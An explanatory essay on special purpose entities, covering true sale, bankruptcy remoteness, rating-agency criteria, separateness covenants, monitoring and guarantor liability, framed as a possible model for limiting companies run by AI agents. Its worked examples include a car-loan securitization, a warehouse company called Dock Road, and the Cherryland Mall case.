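# Special purpose entities as a model for limiting AI-run organizations

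## What is a special purpose entity, and why is it kept to one activity?

A special purpose entity (SPE), also called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), is a company or trust that a firm sets up to do one narrow thing, under founding documents that bar it from doing anything else. It usually owns a pool of loans or a single building and borrows against it. The firm that creates the SPE, and typically supplies its assets, is the sponsor. Through a securitization, a car lender can get cash now for loans its customers will repay over five years. It sells the loans to an SPE, which pays for them by issuing debt and repays the debt from the customers' instalments.

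Many organizations have a stated purpose, but few lose anything by drifting from it. Lenders and rating agencies read the stated purpose of a special purpose entity (SPE) closely, and a breach can cost someone money. That makes the SPE a possible model for companies in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions. A draft Delaware bill of June 2026 would recognize this newer kind of company in law.

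*Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* (Gorton and Souleles, 2007) calls SPEs "robot firms" because the typical SPE has no staff or premises and nothing to decide, not because it uses artificial intelligence. A trustee takes in cash and pays it out under rules set in advance in the SPE's documents, and outside firms do the rest of the work.

### One pool of car loans

Suppose a car lender has made 5,000 loans of $20,000 each, $100 million in all, at an average interest rate of 9%. It sets up an SPE and sells it the loans. The SPE sells investors $80 million of senior notes at 5% and $15 million of junior notes at 8%, and pays the $95 million to the lender. For the remaining $5 million, the lender takes a certificate that entitles it to whatever is left after the SPE has paid the noteholders.

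The car owners need not notice any change. They send their instalments to the servicer, a firm the SPE hires to collect payments and deal with borrowers, which is very often the sponsor itself. The servicer passes the money to the trustee. If nobody repaid any principal in the first year, the loans would bring in $9 million of interest. With a servicing fee of 1%, $1 million would go to the servicer, $4 million to the senior noteholders and $1.2 million to the junior ones. The remaining $2.8 million would absorb defaults, and anything left over would go back to the sponsor. Few investors will inspect 5,000 loans, so rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch examine the pool and the SPE's documents and grade each class of notes.

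Losses eat into the sponsor's stake, then into the junior notes, and reach the senior notes last. Leaving interest aside, the principal would come back like this:

| Loans never repaid | Senior notes ($80m) | Junior notes ($15m) | Sponsor's stake ($5m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $80m | $15m | $2m |
| $12m | $80m | $8m | nothing |
| $25m | $75m | nothing | nothing |

Real transactions involve the same parties and more layers. Santander Consumer USA's *Drive Auto Receivables Trust 2025-2* (2025) is the prospectus of a trust that issues about $1.6 billion of notes backed by car loans, nearly all of them to subprime borrowers. About $983 million of the notes are senior Class A notes, which pay between 4.1% and 4.3% interest. The most junior notes, $218 million of Class D, pay 4.9%. A reserve account worth at least 1% of the loan pool also backs the notes. Santander Consumer USA is the sponsor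 and another Santander company is the servicer, but the notes are the obligation of the trust alone, and neither the sponsor nor its affiliates guarantee them.

Suppose the lender in the example fails after two years, owing far more than it has. Its creditors will look for anything of value, and the car loans that people are still repaying may be the most valuable thing they find. They can reach the loans if the lender only borrowed against them, but not if it made a true sale, which is a transfer that a court will treat as a sale. After a true sale, the car owners keep paying and so does the SPE. The main disruption is that the SPE may have to find another firm to collect the payments, because the failed lender was also the servicer.

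If a court decides instead that the "sale" was really a $95 million loan secured by the car loans, the car loans belong to the bankrupt lender's estate, and the noteholders' repayment is at risk. A US rule called the automatic stay halts most attempts by creditors to seize an estate's property as soon as a bankruptcy case begins. *Bankruptcy Remoteness*, a white paper by McDonald, Archambault and colleagues on an American Bar Association committee, explains that the court may then let the failed lender spend the collections on its own running costs, or pledge the car loans again to a new creditor who ranks ahead of the SPE.

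Judges give the most weight to recourse, meaning how far the seller must cover the buyer's losses. If the car lender had promised to replace every loan that went bad, the investors would have been relying almost entirely on the lender's credit rather than the car owners'. But judges have no formula to apply, and McDonald and colleagues list six cases with similar facts, two of which courts treated as sales and four as loans. They found no published decision that settled the question for a securitization. The sponsor's remaining stake makes a true sale harder to establish, so most sponsors pass the assets through two SPEs in turn. The first SPE holds the stake and the second issues the notes.

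### Three ways into bankruptcy

A true sale protects the loans from the sponsor's creditors, but the SPE can still enter bankruptcy itself, and the automatic stay would then delay the noteholders just the same. So lawyers also try to make the SPE bankruptcy-remote, meaning unlikely to enter bankruptcy itself or to be drawn into its sponsor's. Schwarcz, in *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring*, identifies three routes into bankruptcy that they have to block.

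One risk is that the SPE itself files for bankruptcy. US law sets no test of financial distress for a company that files voluntarily, so a sponsor in difficulty might put a healthy SPE into bankruptcy to get at its cash. A promise never to file is unenforceable, but the SPE's documents can require the consent of an independent director, someone with no ties to the sponsor, before it files.

Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy, though only if it is generally failing to pay its debts as they fall due or if a custodian has taken charge of its property. Restricting an SPE to one activity greatly reduces this risk. An entity that only holds car loans has no suppliers to leave unpaid and no product that might injure anybody, so it has few creditors beyond its noteholders. Firms that deal with it commonly agree not to petition for its bankruptcy until a year and a day after it has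 repaid its debt. Some SPEs are also designed to avoid defaulting when their assets perform badly. In credit-card securitizations, Gorton and Souleles explain, the notes start to repay early if the card balances earn no more than they cost in interest, fees and bad debts for three months running. The investors get their principal back sooner than planned, and the SPE has broken no promise that would let them force it into bankruptcy.

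The remaining route is substantive consolidation, a court order that pools the assets and debts of legally separate entities in bankruptcy. In an example from McDonald and colleagues, a solvent SPE has assets of $2 million and debts of $1 million, while its insolvent affiliate has assets of $2 million and debts of $4 million. If the two stay separate, the SPE's creditors recover everything and the affiliate's creditors recover half. If the court pools them, there is $4 million to meet $5 million of claims, so all creditors recover 80%. The affiliate's creditors gain $1.2 million, of which $200,000 comes from the SPE's creditors and $1 million from its owner. Courts use this power sparingly, and SPEs usually guard against it by keeping their money, records and dealings visibly separate from the sponsor's.

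None of this makes an SPE bankruptcy-proof. Ramos Muñoz (2015), in *Bankruptcy-remote transactions and bankruptcy law*, points out that "bankruptcy-remote" is a commercial term with two senses. Some people mean only that the sponsor's creditors cannot take the SPE's assets, which is not very different from the protection any separate company has. Others mean that the SPE will stay out of all bankruptcy proceedings. This claim is more ambitious because it amounts to opting out of a public procedure by private arrangement, and judges have more reason to resist it.

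### What the narrowness is worth

Investors "pay more" for notes by accepting less interest. If the car lender had to offer 8% on its own bonds, raising $95 million would cost it $7.6 million a year, compared with $5.2 million through the SPE. Buyers of the SPE's notes have to judge 5,000 car loans, while buyers of the lender's bonds have to judge its managers, its competitors, its other debts and whatever it decides to do next year. For this reason, rating agencies often grade an SPE's debt above its sponsor's. If the SPE were free to try a second line of business, even a promising one, its investors would again face the uncertainty they had accepted a lower return to avoid.

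Schwarcz cites the economist Hayne Leland, who estimated the benefit at almost 14% of the value of the securitized assets, and at 20% where the sponsor is a riskier firm. These estimates come from a model, so they are better evidence that the benefit exists than of how large it is. Schwarcz also cites a study by Kenneth Ayotte and Stav Gaon of how the pricing of asset-backed securities changed after a 2001 court ruling cast doubt on whether bankruptcy remoteness would hold. They concluded from the change that the protection significantly lowers borrowing costs.

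The sponsor's health also matters to investors, however. Gorton and Souleles controlled for the quality of the underlying assets and still found that investors in credit-card securitizations demanded significantly higher yields when the sponsor had a weaker credit rating. They suggest this is because investors expect a sponsor to rescue its SPE in bad times, although nothing obliges it to and accounting rules discourage it. Moody's had listed fourteen notable instances of such support between 1989 and 1996. So some of the favourable price depends on investors believing that the sponsor will step in, even though the SPE is meant to be isolated from it. The limits are worth something to investors, but probably less than the whole gap between the two interest rates.

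Scholars also disagree about whether the cheaper funding is a net gain or only a transfer. Ramos Muñoz reports that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki sees SPEs as a way of moving wealth to privileged creditors from those who cannot adjust their terms, a group that would include accident victims. Schwarcz argues instead that the sponsor gets a market price for what it sells, and that its remaining creditors should benefit from the cheap cash. That seems right so long as the cash stays in the business, but cash is easier to squander than a pool of car loans, and an accident victim has no say in how the sponsor spends it.

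### The main kinds, and how common they are

Loan pools are the most visible SPEs because they sell securities to outside investors. The US securities regulator, the SEC, lists mortgages, car leases and credit-card receivables as examples of the assets behind asset-backed securities. The rating agency KBRA forecast about $385.2 billion of new US issues for 2026, roughly 5% more than in 2025. SIFMA, an industry body, reports in *US Asset Backed Securities Statistics* (2026) that issuance had reached $83.4 billion by the end of February, up 7.6% on the year before. Car finance is a large part of the market. The trade journalist Headlam, citing JPMorgan data in *Auto ABS volume up 5.1% YTD through April 24*, reports $57.5 billion of issues so far that year. In Europe, sponsors issued €59.6 billion of securitized debt in the first quarter of 2026, and €1,294.6 billion was outstanding at the end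 of the quarter, according to AFME's *Securitisation Data Report* (2026). Schwarcz cites a much larger figure of $4.24 trillion for US securitization in 2020 alone, which must include the huge market in mortgage-backed securities.

A single-property borrower owns one office block or shopping mall and takes out one mortgage on it, so the lender doesn't have to worry about the developer's other buildings. These entities rarely appear in statistics, but they can be numerous. General Growth Properties, a US property company, had more than 700 subsidiaries and affiliates when it failed in 2009, and many of them were SPEs that each held a single commercial property. A project company builds and runs something like a power plant or toll road and repays its lenders from power sales or tolls, so it has much more to do than a trust that holds car loans. Schwarcz puts outstanding project-finance loans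 in 2020 at $277.6 billion worldwide, including $88.3 billion in the Americas. Airlines also lease aircraft from SPEs. The loan figures measure debt rather than the number of entities, and Gorton and Souleles acknowledged in 2007 that the full extent of SPE use was unknown.

### The ordinary company, which may do anything lawful

Ordinary companies today have almost no limit of this kind, but nineteenth-century companies did. The law then created a company for stated objects, and courts treated any act beyond them as *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and therefore void. In the leading English case, Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche (1875), a company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid.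 The rule was meant to protect shareholders and creditors, but it also hurt outsiders who had dealt with the company in good faith, and it let companies escape bad bargains. Lawyers avoided it by drafting long objects clauses that covered every business they could think of. Legislatures eventually relaxed the rule. Delaware lets a corporation state its purpose as any lawful act or activity, and its statute provides that lack of power does not by itself invalidate what a corporation has done. A shareholder may ask a court to stop an unauthorized transaction, and the corporation may sue the directors responsible, but the outsider's contract normally remains valid. Britain's Companies Act 2006 has much the same effect.

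A sponsor that wants a narrow entity therefore has to restore the old restriction itself, and can no longer count on corporate law to undo acts that fall outside it. So the limits usually appear both in the SPE's founding documents and in its contracts with lenders, who have their own reasons to enforce them.

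## What do its documents forbid, and what is each limit for?

Suppose a property developer buys a warehouse worth $20 million and places it in a new company, Dock Road LLC. The developer is the SPE's sponsor and its only member, the legal term for an owner of a limited liability company (LLC). A bank lends Dock Road $13 million against the building. *Special Bankruptcy-Remote Opinions*, a chapter of a legal handbook, describes this as a common form of SPE loan. The company's founding agreement typically limits it to a narrow purpose and restricts selling its assets, dissolving it and rewriting the agreement. Dock Road's agreement follows this pattern.

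Dock Road's purpose clause allows it only to buy, own, lease out, maintain, finance and sell the warehouse at one named address, and to do anything incidental to those activities.

### The purpose clause and its gaps

The clause protects the bank mainly from creditors nobody planned for. If Dock Road also ran a fleet of trucks, an injured cyclist could sue it for more than it has. The bank can ask suppliers and advisers to promise in advance that they won't force the company into bankruptcy, but it can't ask the cyclist because it doesn't know beforehand who will be injured.

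But the clause alone doesn't restrict a determined sponsor much. Dock Road could mortgage the warehouse a second time, because the clause lets it finance the building. It could let the rent go into the developer's bank account while staying in the warehouse business. It could merge into a company with a different purpose, or file for bankruptcy when the developer got into trouble. The developer, as the only member, could also rewrite the clause.

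Even a clear breach may have no consequences. *Structured Finance Criteria Introduced for Cayman Islands Special-Purpose Entities*, by three S&P lawyers (Vernier, Dawson and Bell, 2002), describes the position in the Cayman Islands. As in Delaware, an act outside the company's stated objects still takes effect, and only the company and its insiders can sue over it. They have little reason to sue if the directors are connected with a shareholder who wanted the act done. The noteholders have the most to lose, but they have no right to sue.

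S&P generally preferred to see the restriction in the founding documents. A restriction there could give grounds for legal proceedings in some jurisdictions, outsiders could read it, and directors were more likely to remember it. For Cayman companies, whose founding documents are not public and give only weak grounds for proceedings, Vernier and colleagues accepted a restriction in the transaction contracts alone. A noteholder who can't enforce a company's charter can still enforce a promise the company made to the noteholders or their trustee. For Dock Road, it would be sensible to put the same limit in both the founding documents and the contracts.

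### The S&P checklist

S&P Global Ratings' *Asset Isolation And Special-Purpose Entity Methodology* (2017) lists seven features that the agency considers when it judges whether an SPE is bankruptcy-remote:

- restricted objects and powers
- limits on debt
- independent directors
- restrictions on mergers and reorganizations
- limits on amending the founding documents
- separateness from other companies
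- a security interest over the SPE's assets, meaning a right for the holders of the rated debt to be paid from them first

The 2017 criteria do not cover US SPEs, which the agency covered in separate documents. But in their account of US practice, McDonald and colleagues cite a May 2019 S&P edition with the same seven features. They advise sponsors to include the usual terms even where a court might not fully respect them, because a deal without them may not get the rating it needs and investors' analysts will look for them.

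S&P calls bankruptcy remoteness a matter of opinion, so no single feature on its list settles whether an SPE is bankruptcy remote, and it accepts that local law may make up for a missing feature. It justifies each feature by reasoning about what owners and creditors would have reason to do, and does not count how often SPEs fail without it. The argument is mostly persuasive, but it is easier to follow with an example of a real temptation.

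### Debt, mergers and sales

Dock Road earns $1.3 million a year in rent after running costs. Interest on its mortgage at 6% takes $780,000, which leaves $520,000. A second loan of $5 million at 10% would cost another $500,000 a year, leaving only $20,000. The company would then miss a payment if the building stood empty for a month, and the second lender would have a reason to try to force it into bankruptcy.

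SPE documents restrict new borrowing, with exceptions for debt that should leave existing lenders no worse off. S&P Global Ratings may accept extra debt that ranks behind the rated debt, or that has and keeps the same rating as that debt. Vernier and colleagues applied the limit to any obligation that might involve paying money, including guarantees and indemnities. Otherwise, a sponsor could keep the SPE from borrowing but still have it guarantee someone else's debt.

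S&P may also accept debt backed by a separate set of assets. For example, a card lender might sell several pools of receivables to one SPE, which issues a series of notes against each pool. S&P then considers whether each series has its own assets, security and expenses, and whether its noteholders have given up any claim on the other pools if their own falls short. So an SPE with one activity can do more than one deal, provided that its contracts separate the deals as fully as using separate companies would.

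A merger could undo all of this. If Dock Road merged with a construction firm, the combined company would own the warehouse and owe the construction firm's debts. If the developer sold its stake in Dock Road, the risk would be smaller, but the new owner might be weaker or have other plans for the rent. S&P therefore looks for restrictions on both mergers and such sales.

Bans on asset sales protect the assets that lenders rely on. A trust free to sell its car loans could sell the good ones and keep the bad. Dock Road will want to sell its warehouse one day, but its loan agreement requires the bank's consent unless the sale repays the mortgage in full.

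Dissolution can also happen by accident. A Delaware LLC may dissolve if it has no members left, and Dock Road has only one. According to McDonald and colleagues, the agreement usually solves this by naming a "special member", typically the independent manager, who becomes a member the moment the sponsor ceases to be one. The company then survives and still owes its debts.

### Keeping the company separate

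If a sponsor treats an SPE's money as its own, a court may do the same. Separateness covenants are meant to prevent substantive consolidation and a related remedy, piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards the boundary between a company and its owner. McDonald and colleagues list seventeen typical covenants, which fall into four groups:

- Money: the SPE keeps its own accounts, doesn't mix its assets with anyone else's, pays its debts and any staff from its own funds, and has enough staff and capital for its business.
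- Records: it keeps its own books and financial statements and observes the formalities in its founding documents.
- Dealings: it trades with affiliates on market terms, pays a fair share of any office it shares with them, and doesn't guarantee their debts, lend to them, pledge assets for them or buy its owners' debt or shares.
- Appearance: it does business in its own name, uses its own stationery, invoices and checks, presents itself as a separate entity, and corrects anyone it knows to be mistaken about that.

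The stationery covenant is meant to keep creditors from mistaking Dock Road and the developer for one business. Suppose a roofing firm gets an order on the developer's letterhead and a check from the developer's account. It may reasonably believe that the developer is its customer and owns the warehouse. If the developer fails, creditors with this belief can argue that they dealt with a single business and that the court should treat it as one. The duty to correct misunderstandings applies once a mistake like this has been made. If the roofer addresses its next invoice to the developer, Dock Road has to correct the mistake.

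The requirement to deal on market terms stops the developer from charging Dock Road too much or too little. If the developer manages the warehouse for three times the usual fee, it is draining the SPE, and if it charges nothing, Dock Road starts to look like a department of the developer that couldn't survive alone. The ban on buying the sponsor's debt stops Dock Road from putting its spare rent into the developer's bonds. Even if the bonds looked like a sound investment, that money would then depend on the developer's survival, and the SPE is meant to protect the bank from that risk.

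An SPE usually has no staff. *Securitisation 2023* (2023), a legal guide, explains that restricting an SPE from having employees and unrelated property reduces the chance of unrelated liabilities. This restriction is compatible with a covenant to keep a sufficient number of staff if the entity needs none, as with a trust that holds car loans. For a building with a full-time caretaker, Dock Road would either employ the caretaker itself or pay a manager a proper fee to do so.

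McDonald and colleagues stress that the presence of the covenants won't satisfy a bankruptcy court by itself and that the SPE has to comply with them. Dock Road can honour its debt limit by doing nothing, but these covenants require ongoing work, such as opening the right bank account and putting the right name on each invoice.

### Who can put it into bankruptcy

Dock Road's agreement requires the consent of an independent manager, the LLC equivalent of an independent director, before the company files for bankruptcy. This guards against a filing that suits the developer but doesn't help the SPE. McDonald and colleagues stress that the requirement does not give the manager a right to block bankruptcy on the lender's behalf. The manager has duties to the company and must consider the consequences of refusing as well as of agreeing. If Dock Road were insolvent, bankruptcy might be the right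 choice.

Drafters try instead to control whose interests the manager weighs. In a clause that McDonald and colleagues reproduce, the manager is to consider only the company, its creditors, and the member's financial stake in the company, not the sponsor's other businesses. Delaware law lets an LLC narrow duties this way but generally doesn't let a corporation do so, which is probably one reason lenders and rating agencies often prefer the LLC. Since General Growth Properties failed in 2009, agreements have also tended to let the sponsor remove an independent manager only for cause, such as bad faith or fraud, and only after giving notice. Otherwise, the sponsor could replace the manager with one more willing to approve a bankruptcy the day before filing.

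An independent manager is useful only if the managers hold the power to file for bankruptcy. In jurisdictions where shareholders can also start the process, S&P Global Ratings may look for an independent shareholder whose vote is also required. A Cayman company's shareholders can put it into voluntary liquidation, but its directors normally cannot, so Vernier and colleagues asked for limits on the shareholders' votes instead of an independent director. Canadian securitization trusts have no board, so S&P considers whether the trustee is an independent trust company and how much power it has to end the trust early.

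Some US lenders have tried the more direct method of taking a "golden share", a tiny stake that carries a veto over bankruptcy. Courts have tended to refuse to enforce the veto when its holder is really a lender, since it lets a creditor keep the company out of bankruptcy for the creditor's own benefit. McDonald and colleagues think golden shares add little or nothing to a securitization, and warn that the shares might annoy the judge considering the rest of the structure.

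### Promises from creditors

The independent manager can't stop a creditor from forcing the company into bankruptcy, so creditors promise not to petition. Their promises outlast the SPE's debt because a bankruptcy court can sometimes reverse payments that a company made shortly before it failed. If a supplier could petition the day after the noteholders were paid, the noteholders might have to return the money. Vernier and colleagues set this extra period for Cayman SPEs at six months, or whatever other period the law on such payments requires, instead of the American year and a day.

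Many lawyers believe that US courts would enforce these promises, but McDonald and colleagues found no case that directly addresses the question. Enforcement is even less certain in Japan. S&P Global Ratings notes an argument that a Japanese court may accept a petition from a creditor who promised not to bring one, so it considers whether Japanese deals also give creditors less to gain from petitioning.

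An SPE's documents can limit recourse, so that creditors can claim only against the SPE's own assets. Suppose Dock Road defaults and its warehouse sells for $10 million, leaving the bank $3 million short. The bank cannot pursue the company for the shortfall, and it can pursue the developer only if the developer has signed a separate guaranty. In a securitization, suppliers and other creditors accept the same limit and an agreed order of payment. Once the assets run out, the SPE owes them nothing more, so a creditor has little reason to take it to a bankruptcy court. The bank accepts this risk in advance and can price it by assessing the building.

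The security interest discourages insolvency petitions from creditors who have not promised to refrain from filing them. If the holders of the rated debt have first claim on everything the SPE owns, another creditor would gain little by filing. In Australia and New Zealand, S&P Global Ratings gives this enough weight that security over all the assets, together with a feature such as charitable ownership of the shares, can reassure it about as much as an independent director would.

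### Why a charity may own the shares

A sponsor that owns an SPE always has some power over it and some reason to use that power. Offshore deals often avoid this by having a professional firm, the share trustee, hold the shares on trust for charitable purposes, so that no operating company owns the SPE. Such an SPE is called an "orphan" because it has no parent whose bankruptcy could draw it into the proceedings. Vernier and colleagues wrote that S&P would not normally ask for a legal opinion on consolidation with the parent in such a case.

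The charity is not there to run the business, and it usually receives little more than a nominal sum. The share trustee still votes the shares, so it makes promises of its own. It agrees not to dispose of the shares, and not to vote for liquidation until about six months after the rated debt is gone. It may depart from either promise if it decides that doing so is in the noteholders' best interests, or if the noteholders' trustee directs it to. An orphan SPE's owner can therefore act almost only for the SPE's creditors. That owner also has no large stake of its own in spotting bad management, so more depends on the contracts.

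### Who can change the rules

The limits described so far would offer little protection if the sponsor could delete them. S&P Global Ratings therefore considers whether the SPE is restricted from amending its founding documents for as long as the rated debt is outstanding. European SPEs usually have express restrictions in those documents or an independent shareholder who must approve any change. This shareholder's stake is also called a golden share, but the American version requires the holder's consent to a bankruptcy filing rather than to changes in the documents.

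Dock Road's agreement requires the bank's written consent to change the company's purpose, its separateness covenants or the powers of its independent manager. Changing the consent requirement also requires the bank's consent, because the developer could otherwise remove it first and then change the rest. Limits in the loan agreement don't need this protection, because neither party to a contract can normally change it alone.

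Under the milder Cayman criteria, the share trustee agreed to give S&P written notice before changing the founding documents, but did not need its permission. Notice lets S&P reconsider its rating, which may deter a sponsor that wants to borrow again, but S&P can't block the change.

General law can also override a restriction. Under a rule from the English case Saunders v Vautier, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it if they all have legal capacity and all agree, whatever its documents require. Canadian SPEs are often trusts, and the rule would allow the beneficiaries to dissolve one before its investors were repaid. S&P considers whether the trust deed avoids this by letting the trustee choose the beneficiary from a class, such as registered charities. Until the trustee chooses, it is hard to gather everyone who would have to agree.

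### How another agency compares

Moody's has released its own criteria on the bankruptcy remoteness of SPEs, according to the law firm Orrick, and Fitch covers the subject in an appendix to its *Global Structured Finance Rating Criteria*.

The *General Methodology for Rating Asset Backed and Structured Finance Obligations* (2021) from Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, covers much of the same ground as S&P's criteria: the attributes of the SPE, the true sale, the security interest and protection against consolidation. But Egan-Jones states that it typically does not review the transaction documents and analyses documents and legal questions only in limited cases. When investors rather than the issuer pay for the rating, it works mainly from public information such as trustees' reports. It is also not registered with the SEC as a recognized rating agency for asset-backed securities. So although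 the two agencies agree fairly well on what makes an SPE safe, a rating from Egan-Jones is much weaker evidence that anyone has read the transaction documents.

### Six acts by the warehouse company

A year after the loan, the developer has six ideas for Dock Road.

| Proposed act | Does the agreement allow it? | Term that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof for $150,000 and pay the bill in 30 days | Yes | Purpose clause, with an exception to the debt limit for ordinary bills |
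| Buy the plot next door for cash | No | Purpose clause |
| Lend $400,000 of spare cash to the developer | No | Separateness covenant against loans to affiliates |
| Change the purpose clause to cover the plot next door | Only if the bank consents | Limit on amendments |
| File for bankruptcy because the developer is short of money | Only if the independent manager consents | Independent manager |
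| Put solar panels on the roof and sell the power | Unclear | Purpose clause, perhaps the debt limit |

The roof repair shows why even a strict SPE needs an exception to its debt limit. A 30-day bill is a debt, so without an exception Dock Road would be in breach whenever a contractor sent an invoice. The bank and the developer both want a sound roof, so the agreement allows ordinary bills up to a fixed amount.

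Buying the plot would breach the purpose clause, even though it might be a good investment and would need no borrowing. The clause limits the entity to one named property because new land could bring contamination claims or a dispute with a builder. The contract with the seller would probably still be valid, so the bank relies on the entity's matching promise in the loan agreement for protection.

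The purpose clause might not forbid the loan to the developer, who could argue that looking after spare cash is incidental to owning a building. The separateness covenant forbids it regardless. Yet Dock Road may pay the developer the same $400,000 as a distribution of profit if its mortgage payments are up to date. Both payments take cash out of the company, but only the loan leaves Dock Road with a claim on its own sponsor, which may be worth nothing just when Dock Road needs it.

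The solar panels are harder to judge. If their power runs the warehouse's lights and the tenant's forklifts, the panels look like an improvement to the building. If most of it goes to the grid, Dock Road is in the electricity business, with a new customer, new equipment and new sources of liability. Borrowing to buy the panels would breach the debt limit however the power was used. Leasing the roof to an energy firm that owned the same panels and sold the power itself would probably be safe, because the purpose clause allows leasing.

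The word "incidental" is imprecise, and the drafters could not have listed every future use of a warehouse roof. A careful developer would describe the plan to the bank and ask for written consent before ordering the panels. A less careful one would decide the panels were incidental and go ahead, and the bank might not find out until something went wrong.

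## Who checks the limits, and what does a breach cost?

Lenders and rating agencies generally monitor an SPE closely before a deal closes. Afterwards, most of the monitoring concerns whether the money is coming in, so an SPE that pays on time may be able to break a covenant without anyone outside noticing.

### Before the deal closes

S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate And Monitor EMEA Structured Finance Transactions* (2016) describes the agency's procedure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Analysts weigh five factors: the credit quality of the assets, legal risk, the competence of the firms that run the deal, the reliability of the firms that hold its cash or owe it money, and whether the cash will cover the notes. The SPE's limits fall under legal risk. The analysts read the transaction documents, usually visit the originator or the servicer, and often ask for an outside firm's check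 of the loan data.

Law firms usually also provide two formal opinions, one on the true sale and one on substantive consolidation. The consolidation opinion predicts how a judge would treat the SPE, normally assuming that it will keep its separateness covenants. The lawyers don't promise to check whether it does.

### After the deal closes

S&P typically receives a performance report every quarter and tracks the figures that change, such as late payments, defaults, recoveries and the size of any reserves. It reviews legal risk at least once a year, mainly to see whether the law has changed or the parties have amended the deal. Otherwise it considers its first analysis of the SPE unlikely to change. Its description of its monitoring doesn't mention checking whether the SPE has kept its covenants. S&P tests the data it receives for gaps and anomalies, and it may withdraw a rating if the information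 is poor enough. But it states that it performs no audit and has no duty to verify what it receives.

This approach suits a trust that holds car loans, because the trust has no staff who might mix up its bank accounts or start a side business. It suits Dock Road, the warehouse company, less well, because the developer who made the promises also runs the company.

Lenders often pool commercial mortgages and sell them to a securitization trust, which issues commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). If Dock Road's bank did this, one SPE would owe its debt to another, and the trust would rely on a servicer to deal with the borrower. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Principles Of Credit Ratings* (2011), a servicer's main jobs are to collect payments, chase late ones, foreclose, track the cash and report to investors. The trustee usually does less. Until a default, a US bond trustee generally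 has only the duties its contract spells out, and it may rely on the certificates it receives. For notes sold to the public, SEC rules require servicers to report each year on whether they met a list of servicing standards, and an accountant reports on that assessment. Those standards cover the servicer's own work, above all how it handled the money.

The most direct check on the covenants is often a compliance certificate, in which the borrower itself states that it is not in default. Suppose Dock Road quietly lends $400,000 to the developer, which its separateness covenants forbid. The usual checks have very different chances of exposing the loan:

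| Check | What it covers | Would it expose the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating surveillance | Payments, changes in the law or the documents | Only if mortgage payments suffered |
| Servicer's reports | Rent, mortgage payments, the state of the building | Probably not |
| Compliance certificate | The borrower's own statement that it has kept its promises | Only if the developer was honest |
| Audit of Dock Road's accounts | Whether the accounts are accurate | Probably, some months later |
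| Bank account controlled by the lender | Rent as it arrives | It could prevent the loan while the cash was still in the account |

Certificates have some value, because a false one is a further breach and may be fraud. But the lender-controlled account is the only check here that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a breach. Tenants pay their rent straight into it, the bank takes out what it needs for interest, taxes and insurance, and Dock Road gets the rest. After releasing that money, the bank has to rely on certificates and audits again.

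We can't tell from court cases how often SPEs break their separateness covenants. A lender has little reason to look for a breach while the borrower is paying, and less reason to sue over one, so the cases come mostly from loans that have already failed. One reform Schwarcz discusses for bankruptcy-remote deals is more monitoring by lenders.

### Who pays for the rating

The sponsor or the SPE usually pays the rating agency, although investors rely on the rating. A sponsor can sound out several agencies and hire the most generous, so a stricter agency may lose business. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states that its wish for fees had influenced its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

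That dispute was about how S&P judged the risk of the assets. Sponsors probably have less reason to shop around over SPE covenants, since an independent director and a separate bank account cost little compared with what a better rating saves. The conflict may matter more for monitoring. A sponsor has no reason to pay someone to look for its own breaches, and each investor would rather that another investor paid. Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings avoid the sponsor's influence, but they rely on public information, which is unlikely to reveal Dock Road's loan to the developer.

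### What the lender can do about a breach

Breaking a covenant is normally a default under the loan agreement, even if every payment arrived on time. Dock Road's bank could then keep the spare rent, which would cost the developer up to $520,000 a year. The bank could also demand the whole $13 million at once and foreclose on the warehouse if the company couldn't pay.

Securitizations often have automatic remedies too. S&P Global Ratings describes triggers that change the order in which the deal pays people. For example, if losses on a pool of car loans passed a set level, cash that would have gone to the sponsor might go to the senior noteholders instead. Nobody has to sue, but a trigger like this depends on how the loans perform, so a breach that didn't hurt their performance wouldn't set it off.

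Foreclosure is a weak threat once a building has lost much of its value. If the warehouse would sell for only $10 million, the developer has already lost its investment and has little reason not to take the rent while it can, or put the company into bankruptcy to delay the bank. A recourse guaranty gives the developer more to lose, because the sponsor or its owner promises to be personally liable for the SPE's debt if stated covenants are broken. Without such a breach, the loan is nonrecourse, meaning the lender can recover only from the building.

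Some terms make the owner liable only for the loss that a breach caused. If Dock Road never got its $400,000 back, the developer would owe the bank $400,000. Other terms make the owner liable for the whole debt, so the developer would owe the full $3 million shortfall after the sale. Liability for the whole debt is usually much more expensive, but the owner pays only if the loan defaults and the building doesn't cover the debt, whereas liability for losses can arise while the loan is in good standing.

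An owner can even become liable for what somebody else did. Fennemore (2012), a law firm, describes *111 Debt Acquisition Holdings v. Six Ventures*, in which one of several guarantors put the borrower into bankruptcy. The lender won the whole shortfall from the guarantors, including those who had not joined the filing. This seems harsh, but one guarantor had at least done what the guaranty was meant to prevent. In two Michigan cases of December 2011, liability did not require anyone to have done so.

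### Cherryland: insolvency as a breach

Butzel Long's *Court finds recourse liability against a guarantor due to borrower insolvency* (2012) recounts how a partnership that owned Cherryland Mall, near Traverse City, borrowed $8.7 million from Archon Financial in 2002. David Schostak, of the property firm Schostak Brothers, signed a guaranty. The partnership later defaulted, and Wells Fargo, which by then held the loan, foreclosed. The bank bought the mall at auction for $6 million, about $2.1 million less than it was owed, and sued Schostak for the difference.

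In *Wells Fargo Bank, NA v Cherryland Mall Limited Partnership* (2013), the Michigan Court of Appeals held Schostak liable because the partnership had become insolvent. His guaranty covered the full debt if the partnership failed to maintain its status as a single purpose entity "as required by" the mortgage. The mortgage's section headed "Single Purpose Entity/Separateness" included a promise that the borrower "is and will remain solvent". The court held that the partnership lost its single-purpose status when it broke that promise.

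The partnership lost that status without opening a second business or mixing its money with anyone else's. Butzel Long notes that the documents never defined "single purpose entity", so the judges worked out the meaning by reading the documents together. They held that failing to remain solvent was a violation, whatever the reason.

This nearly defeated the purpose of the nonrecourse loan. An owner needs such a loan most when the building is worth less than the debt, but an SPE that owns only that building will usually be insolvent at that point. If Dock Road had made the same promise, its developer would have been protected while the warehouse was worth $20 million but not once it was worth $10 million.

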